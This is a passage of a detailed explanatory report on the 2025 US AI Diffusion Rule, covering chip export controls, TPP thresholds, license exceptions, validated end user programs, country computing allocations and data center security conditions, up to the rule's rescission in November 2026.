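# Security requirements for foreign data centers under the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule, its withdrawal and its replacement

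## How US export controls came to cover foreign data centers

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was a US regulation on the worldwide trade in advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule sorted foreign countries into three groups. Eighteen listed allies could import the chips almost freely. Arms-embargoed countries, including China, stayed largely shut out, as did Macau. The rest were middle countries, where a company that wanted chips in bulk had to show that its data center met a long set of security conditions. BIS also controlled, for the first time, where companies could store closed model weights, the unpublished learned numbers that make up an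 AI model.

BIS never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not be enforced, and BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, in a new regulation about who may use computing power remotely. Many of the 2025 rule's mechanisms came from older export controls, and its conditions are hard to understand without knowing those controls.

### Licenses, exceptions and control numbers

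The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and directs the President to act mainly through the Commerce Department (Government Accountability Office, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, decides on license applications and investigates violations.

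Those regulations cover three kinds of movement, as the law firm King & Spalding explained in *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024): exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. A transfer gives an item to a new user or puts it to a new use.

To find out whether moving an item requires a license, an exporter first looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character control number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The exporter must also check the destination, the buyer and the intended use, so the same chip may need a license for one country but not another, or for only a few buyers within a country.

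A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The regulations state in advance whether BIS will lean toward approving applications, lean toward denying them, or judge each case on its facts. A license exception lets exporters ship a controlled item without applying for a license if they meet stated conditions. In 2023, BIS created an exception for certain weaker AI chips. To use it for China, an exporter need only notify BIS before the first shipment and wait up to 25 days while the government decides whether to object.

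### Why the rules cover chips made in Taiwan

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A chip can go from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States, in which case it is not a US export in the ordinary sense.

US jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip depends on how the chip was made. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under US export regulations if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is such a product. Chipmaking relies heavily on American design software and machinery, so the rule can reach many chips made abroad.

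There are several foreign direct product rules, and BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists separate technologies and separate destinations or users for each. When an item falls under the regulations, a company must still determine whether the transaction needs a license, according to BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, and many do not. The list of destinations for advanced chips grew over time. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the list is now worldwide, and that BIS kept this scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

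### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS first restricted AI chips as a class on October 7, 2022. It used an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. The controls were aimed at China and Macau and covered advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and some chipmaking equipment. BIS argued that models trained on such chips could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and strengthen mass surveillance.

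A year later BIS judged that the controls had gaps. It had learned that chips just outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as controlled chips. It also cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and using and running data centers outside China that held them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, changed how BIS measured chips and which destinations it restricted.

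The new measure was total processing performance, or TPP. Companies had complained that the 2022 text left several ways to count a chip's operations. BIS agreed and substituted a single score:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so most AI chips support several bit lengths, and a chip's TPP is the highest value it reaches at any of them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824. At 8 bits, it performs roughly twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the result is almost the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore keeps a manufacturer from changing a chip's TPP much just by quoting its speed at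 a different precision.

BIS set the threshold for its strictest controls at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. Buyers could get around a threshold on single chips by combining weaker ones, since three chips that score 1,600 each have the same nominal processing power as one that scores 4,800. BIS therefore added a second test, performance density, which relates a chip's score to its size. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls under the strictest controls if its performance density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier covers weaker chips that a well-funded buyer could still combine to train large models. Both tiers exempt chips that score below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

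TPP also measures whole shipments and data centers. License applicants must add up the TPP of every chip, according to the regulations as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

BIS also extended the license requirement for the strongest chips from China and Macau to every country that US regulations list for national security, missile technology or arms embargo reasons, apart from some close partners. The added countries included some under no embargo, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS said it would generally approve applications for most of these countries but generally refuse them for Macau and arms-embargoed countries. It also began to consider where a buyer's parent company was based, so a subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a license for these chips even in a country where other buyers did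 not.

Renting was harder to fit into this scheme because export rules apply to items, and a customer who rents time on a chip over a network never receives the chip. BIS recognized this problem, and in the 2023 rule it asked cloud companies and others to comment on further rules, including one that would require cloud companies to identify their customers.

### The data center program of October 2024

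After the 2023 rule, a company building a large data center in the Persian Gulf or Vietnam had to obtain licenses for its chips, even if the project was reputable. On October 2, 2024, BIS created an alternative by extending its existing validated end user (VEU) program to data centers. A validated end user is a foreign company or site that BIS has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship controlled items to it without a license for each shipment.

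The program dated from 2007 and covered civilian high-technology trade with China and India. The law firm Nixon Peabody described it as essentially dormant until 2023, when BIS used it to keep some American- and South Korean-owned chip factories in China supplied. The data center version covered countries where advanced chips needed a license, except those under arms embargoes. King & Spalding listed Egypt, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among the eligible countries.

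The 2024 update to the Validated End User (VEU) program was the first to offer foreign data centers easier access to chips in return for security. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) said that operators would commit to US national security requirements and get predictable deliveries. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2024), BIS also wanted American chips to support AI abroad in health care, education and research, provided the chips were in "highly trusted environments".

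An operator applied to a committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments. The operator had to describe its guards, networks, staff policies, suppliers and customers, and agree to visits by US officials. The committee would also consider whether the host country's government had given the US assurances about safe use. If the committee approved, BIS sent a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions, which it would tailor to the site's risks.

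Those requirements address three risks. The most obvious is diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. King & Spalding reported that China, Russia and other restricted countries had repeatedly obtained American technology through buyers in places with looser rules. Under the older VEU program, an approved company could, with permission, transfer items to others in the same country. But the operator of an approved data center could move chips only between its own approved sites. It also had to report its inventory to BIS twice a year, which gave inspectors a list to check against the chips on site.

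A full inventory does not show who is using the chips, so remote access, which means renting chips and using them over a network, was a concern. A Chinese company barred from buying H100s could get much the same benefit by renting them in a third country, while every chip stayed at its recorded location. Operators therefore had to give BIS a list of current customers and an account of how those customers used the computing power. BIS could also cap the amount of computing power an operator supplied to entities or countries of concern.

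In 2024 BIS mostly implied the remaining danger, theft of model weights. Its announcement promised high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at data centers that "house advanced AI systems", which reflects concern about what runs on the chips as well as the chips themselves. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but the resulting weights are files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without training it. The original files stay in place, so neither a chip count nor a customer list would reveal the theft. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued three months after the announcement, added model weights to the control list in their own right.

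When the 2024 program opened, BIS had not publicly named any approved data centers. The program ran only briefly in its original form. By mid-January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule had reworked it into two new authorizations with computing limits and far more detailed security conditions.

### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- January 13, 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule took effect, though BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies 120 days from publication to comply, and a year for three paragraphs of the data center requirements.
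- January 15, 2025: BIS published the rule in the Federal Register.
- January 16, 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set new checks for the factories that make and package advanced chips.
- January 20, 2025: Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president.
- May 13, 2025: The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying.
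- January 15, 2026: With BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), some chip exports to China moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- February 26, 2026: BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House budget office for review.
- March 13, 2026: The budget office announced that BIS had withdrawn that draft, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.
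- May 12, 2026: GAO decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.
- May 31, 2026: BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a license when the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- September 30, 2026: The fiscal year ended without the formal rescission that BIS had planned for it, a plan recorded in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).
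- November 15, 2026: BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls by remote computing.
- November 19, 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

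## Finding the license route and the computing allowance

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to any country. It also offered exceptions and approvals. Which of these an operator planning a data center abroad could use depended on where the chips would be installed and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered.

Most of these routes came with a limit on computing power. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that the agency's earlier controls were based on the danger of even small numbers of chips reaching military and intelligence services in countries of concern. The new limits were aimed at the very large clusters that companies use to train the most advanced models. BIS was therefore much less concerned about a university in Chile buying a few hundred chips than about a company there that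 wanted a hundred thousand.

### Where the site is and who owns the buyer

Twelve of the 18 listed allies were European: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The others were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said it chose places whose governments had taken measures against diversion, and where companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the security interests of the US and its partners. The United States is on the same list in the regulations, so American companies met any requirement to have a headquarters in a listed place.

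The arms-embargoed group had 22 members, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. They included China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cambodia, Iraq and Venezuela. Poland and Switzerland were middle countries, alongside India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

The easiest exception depended on both where the data center was located and where its owner was headquartered. The Paris subsidiary of an Emirati group would have passed the location test for a site in France, a listed ally, but failed the ownership test. A French company building in Malaysia would have met the ownership test but not the location test. A subsidiary of a Chinese group could expect refusal wherever it built.

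| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Site in a listed ally | Site in a middle country |
|---|---|---|
| US or listed ally | Exception for listed allies | Universal VEU, low-volume exception or license |
| Middle country | National VEU, low-volume exception or license | National VEU, low-volume exception or license |
| Arms-embargoed country or Macau | License, normally refused | License, normally refused |

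For a site inside an arms-embargoed country or Macau, BIS kept its existing strict rules whatever the buyer's nationality.

The relevant buyer was the company that owned the chips, which might not own the data center's building or run the servers. BIS told companies that the owner of the computing hardware should apply for VEU status. If a different company operated the hardware, BIS required that company to hold VEU status as well.

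### Buying without an application

The exception for listed allies, formally License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, did not limit the number of chips. A Japanese company, for example, could buy any number of Nvidia chips for a data center in Sweden. The seller had to tell the buyer the chips' control number, obtain a signed certification once, and give written notice with each shipment that it was using the exception.

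In the certification, the buyer promised to get BIS's permission before passing the chips to a company based outside the US and the listed allies, to a prohibited user, or for a prohibited use. It also promised to get permission before renting them to such a company to train a model whose weights BIS controlled. The seller had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

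BIS narrowed this exception on January 16, 2025, one day after publishing it, as part of new checks on chip factories. The amended text, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the regulations), covers the chips themselves only if an approved or authorized designer designed them. This condition would have made little difference to an operator buying from Nvidia, but it mattered for a chip from a little-known design firm.

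For everyone else outside the arms-embargoed group, the simplest route was the low-volume exception, License Exception Low Processing Performance. It covered up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each calendar year, or about 1,700 H100 chips at 15,824 TPP each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that the White House published the same estimate.

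BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) lists the conditions. The annual limit covered the buyer's purchases from all sellers, and BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and the exception did not cover transfers within a country. Before shipping, the seller needed a signed statement that the buyer had not used up its allowance, and it had to send BIS a copy within 30 days after the export. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. A buyer that reached the limit had to report this to BIS.

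One provision helped leasing companies by letting a chip owner headquartered in the US or a listed ally count the chips against the allowance of the company that would operate them. A French firm buying servers for ten customers in ten middle countries could thus use each customer's allowance instead of being limited to 1,700 chips in total.

The manufacturing exception, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, had no TPP limit, but it could not be used to run a data center. BIS wrote it for private companies that develop, make or store the chips and the computers containing them, because much of that work happens in middle countries. A company in Malaysia could receive thousands of H100s, build them into servers and ship the servers on, but it could not use them to train an AI model.

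Companies controlled by a foreign government or with a parent in an arms-embargoed country could not use the manufacturing exception. Chips under this exception did not count against any national limit, but exporters had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each facility and update them at least every six months.

The new limits mostly did not apply to consumer hardware. BIS widened an older exception so that exporters could ship powerful chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, without a license to anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Chips in the weaker controlled tier still needed a license only for the countries BIS had singled out in 2023.

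### Universal and National VEU

An operator that wanted tens of thousands of chips in a middle country needed BIS to vet it in advance. Universal and National VEU had largely the same security requirements, including rules for guards, networks, staff and supply chains. The two programs differed in who could apply and how BIS measured the allowance.

Universal VEU was open to a company if either its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's was in the US or a listed ally. This "either" made the test looser than the one for the listed-ally exception, where both had to be. A single authorization covered data centers in any country outside the arms-embargoed group and Macau. The limits were shares of the AI computing power that the company owned worldwide, together with all its parents and subsidiaries:

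- at most 25% outside the US and the listed allies;
- at most 7% in any single middle country;
- for companies with headquarters in the US, at most 50% outside the US.

The single-country limit in BIS's text banned moving more than 7%, so exactly 7% was allowed. Morrison Foerster described it as a ban on moving 7% or more.

The combined limit was 25%, so a company that used its full 7% in each of three middle countries had 4% left for all the others. BIS did not explain how it arrived at any of the three percentages. Requiring American companies to keep half of their computing power at home fits its stated concern for US leadership in AI, but that concern does not explain why the figure was 50% rather than 40% or 60%.

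National VEU was mainly for companies from middle countries. BIS granted it for one country at a time, so a company building in three countries needed three authorizations. The allowance was a fixed amount of computing power per company in each country, and it rose on a published schedule:

| Period | Ceiling per company per country, in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
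| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Every TPP figure in the schedule is an exact multiple of 15,825, which is almost exactly the TPP of one H100. BIS evidently chose round thousands of H100s and then converted them to TPP.

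The figures are running totals, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the next quarter to reach that quarter's limit of 120,000. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense research institute IDSA, explained this correctly but mistakenly put the final ceiling at about 5 million TPP instead of about 5 billion. Chips that broke, left the country or went to another owner no longer counted toward the total, so an operator could replace old hardware without using up its allowance.

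Several National VEUs could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling, and BIS did not limit how many there could be. Three of them could together have held 960,000 H100s by 2027. In principle, a middle country could therefore have acquired a great deal of computing power, as long as separate companies approved by BIS held it.

### The ordinary license and the country allocation

A buyer without VEU status could apply for a license if it needed more than the low-volume exception allowed. For middle countries, BIS said it would generally approve applications until the country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. Each country's allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it.

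BIS did not divide the allocation by year or reserve any of it for particular buyers, so it was in effect first come, first served, and one large project could take most of it. Several application rules made speculative claims harder. The applicant had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, BIS would generally license no more than the quantity in that order, and the license would normally expire after a year. BIS also set up a public dashboard to show how much of each country's allocation it had licensed.

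A government could raise its country's allocation to as much as 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), twice the basic amount, by assuring the US that it would protect the chips. BIS planned to list the countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when it published the rule. An applicant who wanted more than the basic allocation was to say so in the application and name host-government officials for BIS to contact.

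VEU chips did not count against a country's allocation. BIS illustrated this with an imaginary company, ABC. While ABC has no VEU status, every chip it receives under a license counts against the host country's allocation. Once ABC becomes a National VEU, its new chips count against its own ceiling instead. Chips shipped under the low-volume exception did not count against the country's allocation either, because BIS counted only licensed chips.

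### An American cloud company in Malaysia

Suppose an American company owns computing power equal to one million H100s and wants to build in Malaysia, a middle country. It can't use the exception for listed allies because of the site's location. The low-volume exception would allow the entire group 1,700 H100s a year, far too few for a large data center. The natural choice is Universal VEU.

If the company's total stays at one million, it can have up to 70,000 H100s in Malaysia. It can have no more than 250,000 in all middle countries together, and it must keep at least 500,000 in the US. The calculation changes slightly if it buys new chips for Malaysia, because they also raise the total of which 7% is the limit. With a million elsewhere and none yet in Malaysia, the number of new chips *x* must satisfy

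x ≤ 0.07 × (1,000,000 + x)

which gives about 75,270. The company would then need at least 537,600 H100s in the US, half of its enlarged total. A company that had started with exactly half of its chips at home would have to buy more for American sites before it could fill the Malaysian one.

For a company of this size, 7% is less than a National VEU could get. A Malaysian competitor with National VEU status could have installed 80,000 H100s in the country from the third quarter of 2025, and a total of 320,000 by 2027. An American company would need computing power equal to about 4.6 million H100s for 7% of it to match 320,000.

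The American company would have had to ask BIS whether it could apply for National VEU status instead. Morrison Foerster described that status as being for companies that did not qualify for Universal VEU. BIS was less definite, writing that companies from anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group and Macau could apply, "with certain limitations".

The license route was also unclear about whether a country's allocation limited US and allied companies. Under one provision, BIS would presume approval for any applicant headquartered in the US or a listed ally, with no mention of quantity. Under another, it would presume approval for shipments to a middle country only up to that country's allocation. An American company building in Malaysia would have fallen under both provisions. BIS's example of company ABC at least implies that its licensed chips would have counted against Malaysia's allocation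 of 50,000.

### A Polish company at home

Before the rule, a Polish company could import H100s without a US license if it had no parent company from China or another arms-embargoed country. Poland was not on the rule's list of allies, so under the rule the company would have needed an authorization for every H100.

Suppose a company wants 20,000 H100s, or about 316 million TPP, for a data center near Warsaw. Under the low-volume exception, getting them would take nearly 12 years. A license could cover the whole order at once, but it would use 40% of Poland's allocation, and the application would fail if other Polish buyers had already taken too much. With National VEU status, the company would not depend on how much other buyers had taken, and its order would be half the ceiling for even the first quarter of 2025. But it would have to meet the full set of security conditions, even though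 the data center is fairly modest.

The Polish company could not use Universal VEU. A German company could have built on the neighboring plot under Universal VEU, and so could its Polish subsidiary, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent would be in a listed ally. Even if the Polish company had moved the project to Germany, it could not have used the listed-ally exception, since its headquarters would still be in Poland. It could have applied for a license for a German site, and BIS said it would presume approval for sites in listed allies. The overlap that complicated the American company's case also occurs here, in reverse, because BIS also applied country allocations to companies based in middle countries.

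### An Emirati company at home

An Emirati company faced the same TPP figures as the Polish one, but it had needed licenses for these chips since 2023. Before the new rule published quantities, it had only BIS's judgment of each application to go on. Unlike a Polish buyer, it also needed a license for the weaker tier of chips.

The low-volume exception may not have been available for exports to the Emirates. Its own terms excluded only the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. But another section of the regulations lists the only exceptions that exporters may use for advanced chips in countries, including the Emirates, that the US has listed for national security or missile technology reasons. When BIS revised that list of exceptions in the same rule, it included the manufacturing exception but not the low-volume one.

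BIS probably left it out by mistake, since elsewhere in the rule it described the exception as available to middle countries in general. But a cautious exporter would have wanted an answer from BIS before relying on the exception to ship 1,700 chips to Abu Dhabi.

If this company wanted 100,000 H100s, or 1.582 billion TPP, an ordinary license could not cover them, because that total slightly exceeds even the doubled allocation for the whole country. As a National VEU, the company could reach 100,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the ceiling rose to 1.5825 billion TPP.

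BIS would have had more say over this application than over one for Universal VEU status. It reserved the right to add requirements to a National VEU based on the risks of the location, but promised to attach only the published conditions when it first granted Universal VEU status. In one passage BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a National VEU, but its certification guidelines made an arrangement between the US and host governments a condition of eligibility. On the stricter reading, no Emirati company could have qualified until the United States and the UAE had reached such an arrangement.

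### How the limits age

A limit set in TPP allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. A TPP of 21,000 is a convenient benchmark for a chip newer than the H100. BIS used it as a dividing line in its January 2026 rule on exports to China, and named AMD's MI325X as an example of a chip below it. The last column of the table assumes a chip with twice the H100's TPP.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Chips scoring 21,000 | Chips scoring 31,648 |
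|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 1,280 | 850 |
| Country allocation through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 37,600 | 25,000 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 75,200 | 50,000 |
| National VEU ceiling in 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 241,100 | 160,000 |

The permitted computing power stays the same along each row. A buyer with 25,000 chips twice as powerful as an H100 has, by this measure, as much computing power as one with 50,000 H100s. But if companies in the US and the listed allies double their computing power every year or so, a country whose allocation stays at 790 million TPP falls further behind them each year.

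Universal VEU avoided this problem because its limits were percentages. If the American company in the Malaysian example doubled its worldwide total, its limit for Malaysia would rise from 70,000 to 140,000 H100 equivalents without any action by BIS. The National VEU limit tripled between early 2025 and early 2026 and rose by another factor of about 2.7 by early 2027, but did not rise after that.

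TPP can also exaggerate how much better a new chip is. A chip is scored at the bit length that gives it the highest TPP, so speeding up only operations on the shortest numbers can raise its score for every customer, including those who use longer numbers. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 8,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000 × 4, or 32,000, about double the H100's. For a customer who works in 16 bits, the chip is hardly faster than an H100, but it would use up about twice as much of the allowance.

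TPP can also give too little weight to an improvement. It ignores memory, although the speed at which data reaches the processor often determines how fast an AI model runs. BIS addressed this in its January 2026 rule, under which a chip qualified for case-by-case review only if it fell below both 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory bandwidth. The country allocations and VEU ceilings used only TPP, so a chip with much faster memory counted the same as an older one with the same processor.

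### Objections to the figures

The low-volume exception was an obvious way to try to avoid the larger limits. Ten unrelated buyers in one country, each taking the maximum every year from 2025 to 2027, would together receive 807 million TPP. That is slightly more than the country's allocation, and none of it would count against that allocation.

BIS had anticipated the simplest form of this, one group ordering through many subsidiaries, and counted purchases at the ultimate parent. The ban on distributors and the advance notice of larger shipments would have given its officers names and quantities to compare. But these measures depended on honest statements about ownership. Ten companies set up by one smuggler under different nominal owners would have looked on paper like ten small customers. Still, each company could obtain only 1,700 chips a year, and to build a large cluster the smuggler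 would have had to bring the chips together without BIS noticing, which is harder than ordering them.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's commentary, criticized the uniform country allocation. It doubted that one figure could suit every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", and predicted a compliance nightmare for companies and BIS.

BIS did not address this comparison, but it set a uniform figure to keep unvetted buyers below the number of chips that frontier training requires, which does not depend on the size of the country. Large countries could also exceed the allocation because any number of their companies could become National VEUs. This reasoning is reasonable on security grounds, but it offers little to an Indian company that needs 5,000 chips for ordinary commercial work, finds that earlier applicants have used up the allocation, and has to go through a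 vetting process meant for much larger projects.

BIS explained in only a few sentences how it chose the figures. It studied how large a cluster companies need to train the largest models and how fast such clusters were likely to grow over three years. It then set the National VEU ceilings about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would require. It did not include the underlying estimates in the rule, so outsiders could not check them.

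Some of those estimates can be inferred from the schedule. If the ceiling for early 2026 was a year behind what the most advanced models needed, BIS thought in January 2025 that they needed about 120,000 H100s. By the same reasoning, it expected them to need about 320,000 a year later. This reasoning doesn't work for 2027 because the ceiling stays flat all year, so a National VEU would have fallen further behind during the year if clusters kept growing.

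BIS controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and a rough calculation shows how long the chips allowed under each limit would take to train one. A large training run might achieve 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. At this rate, 50,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The 320,000 H100s of a National VEU in 2027 would take about nine days, while the 1,700 of the low-volume exception would take nearly five years.

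So the low-volume limit kept a single buyer's yearly purchase far below what frontier training requires, as BIS intended. The country allocation and the National VEU ceiling still allowed enough computing power to train a model of that size, and only kept their holders behind companies with larger clusters. For VEUs, BIS relied on a separate rule that prohibited them from training such a model outside the US and the listed allies without its permission.

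The schedule's end date was a problem for anyone financing a building that would last decades. BIS argued that three years of published figures gave industry predictability, and that it could not responsibly set figures for later years while AI, security needs and world politics were changing so fast. It promised that the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would review the allocations every year. A lender considering a Malaysian data center due to open in 2027 would have known how many chips the operator could install that year, but would have had no figure for 2028.

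## Meeting the security conditions

A company that wanted Universal or National VEU status had to accept the 19 numbered paragraphs of conditions in BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which BIS published as Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. Paragraphs 1 to 12 cover vetting, exports, permitted uses and reporting. Paragraphs 13 to 18 contain the security requirements themselves, and paragraph 19 sets out the penalties.

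Under the October 2024 program, BIS had planned to tailor the conditions to each site. The five examples it gave in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) named no technical standards. In 2025 BIS published the conditions in advance, named the standards, and required an outside assessor to check the most technical conditions every year. This left operators less room to negotiate.

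Most of the conditions would have applied from May 15, 2025. BIS gave operators until January 15, 2026 to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which cover site security, the protection of AI systems and staff vetting.

Paragraph 1 was fairly lenient. It required an operator to have a good record on data center security, export compliance and human rights, or a "credible plan" for achieving one, so a new company could qualify. BIS told applicants to identify any other companies that owned the building or employed the guards, and warned that it might want written assurances from those companies.

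### Owners, partners and Chinese equipment

Under paragraph 13, an operator and its parents and subsidiaries had to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence connected to an arms-embargoed country or Macau, which BIS treated like an arms-embargoed country throughout the list. BIS took the test from the manual for companies that handle US classified information and added factors such as the operator's finances, counterintelligence concerns about its managers, and any history of unauthorized technology transfer. BIS set no percentage at which a stake became disqualifying. A Chinese state fund with 30% of the shares would very likely have disqualified an operator, and a small Chinese investor with a seat on the board might have done so too.

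Paragraph 3 exempted small holdings, but only from reporting. Operators had to tell BIS about every ownership stake or similar financial claim held by a company from an arms-embargoed country, or by anyone on Commerce's Entity List of restricted parties or the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons. Operators whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in the US or a listed ally could leave out investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower.

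Because the limit was $1 million or 1%, whichever was lower, the 1% figure mattered only for companies worth less than $100 million. In a company worth $10 billion, a $1 million stake is 0.01% of the shares. Such a company didn't have to report a Chinese fund's $800,000 holding if it traded in London, but did if it traded in Abu Dhabi or was private. BIS also counted related investors together, so two Chinese provincial funds with $600,000 each would have exceeded the $1 million limit. A large listed company may not know who holds every stake of that size, since many investors hold shares through brokers and funds.

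Paragraph 2 required the whole corporate group to have no ties, however small, to the military and military-intelligence organizations that US export rules restrict. BIS counted research agreements and joint activities as ties. A group would have failed if one subsidiary ran a research project with a Chinese military institute, even if that subsidiary had nothing to do with data centers. BIS allowed commercial joint ventures with Chinese companies, but the operator had to disclose them.

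Operators also had to follow US outbound investment rules as if they were US companies. Those rules restrict American investment in Chinese work on advanced chips, quantum computing and AI. A Malaysian cloud company that wanted VEU status might therefore have had to forgo investing in a Chinese AI startup, even though no Malaysian law prohibited it.

Paragraph 3 dealt with equipment too. An operator had to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on three kinds of product:

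- advanced AI chips made by companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries;
- advanced networking equipment made by such companies;
- equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission lists as security risks, including products from Huawei and ZTE.

It also had to obey any Commerce Department decision against a particular foreign technology supplier. King & Spalding had described the 2024 version as a plan to keep out Chinese-origin equipment and Chinese vendors. The 2025 condition on chips and networking was firmer but depended on where the maker was headquartered, so it allowed an American brand's switch assembled in China but not a switch from a Chinese company's factory in Vietnam.

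BIS did not define "dependency", so an operator with one old Huawei router in a branch office couldn't be sure whether it complied. The condition covered chips and networking but left out most other data center hardware. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy study that drew on 21 experts, warned that attackers could plant backdoors in cables, cooling and power systems before installation. It suggested using VEU authorizations to discourage operators from buying such components from China.

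### Moving chips and choosing customers

Paragraph 4 barred an operator from transferring advanced chips, without BIS's permission, to a company located or headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. The ban also covered people working for blacklisted parties or for the governments of those countries, and anyone who presented a high risk of diversion. Selling used servers to a Hong Kong broker would clearly have violated the ban, since US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. A sale to a Dubai broker with no known Chinese connection would have been harder to judge, because BIS did not say how an operator should recognize a high risk.

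Paragraph 7, one of several that covered remote customers, restricted training. Without BIS's permission, an operator could not train a model outside the US and the listed allies if BIS controlled the model's weights, and it could not rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside those countries. A German cloud company would have needed permission to let an Indian company train such a model, even on chips in Frankfurt. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, was allowed if it used no more than 25% of the operations in the original training, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26.

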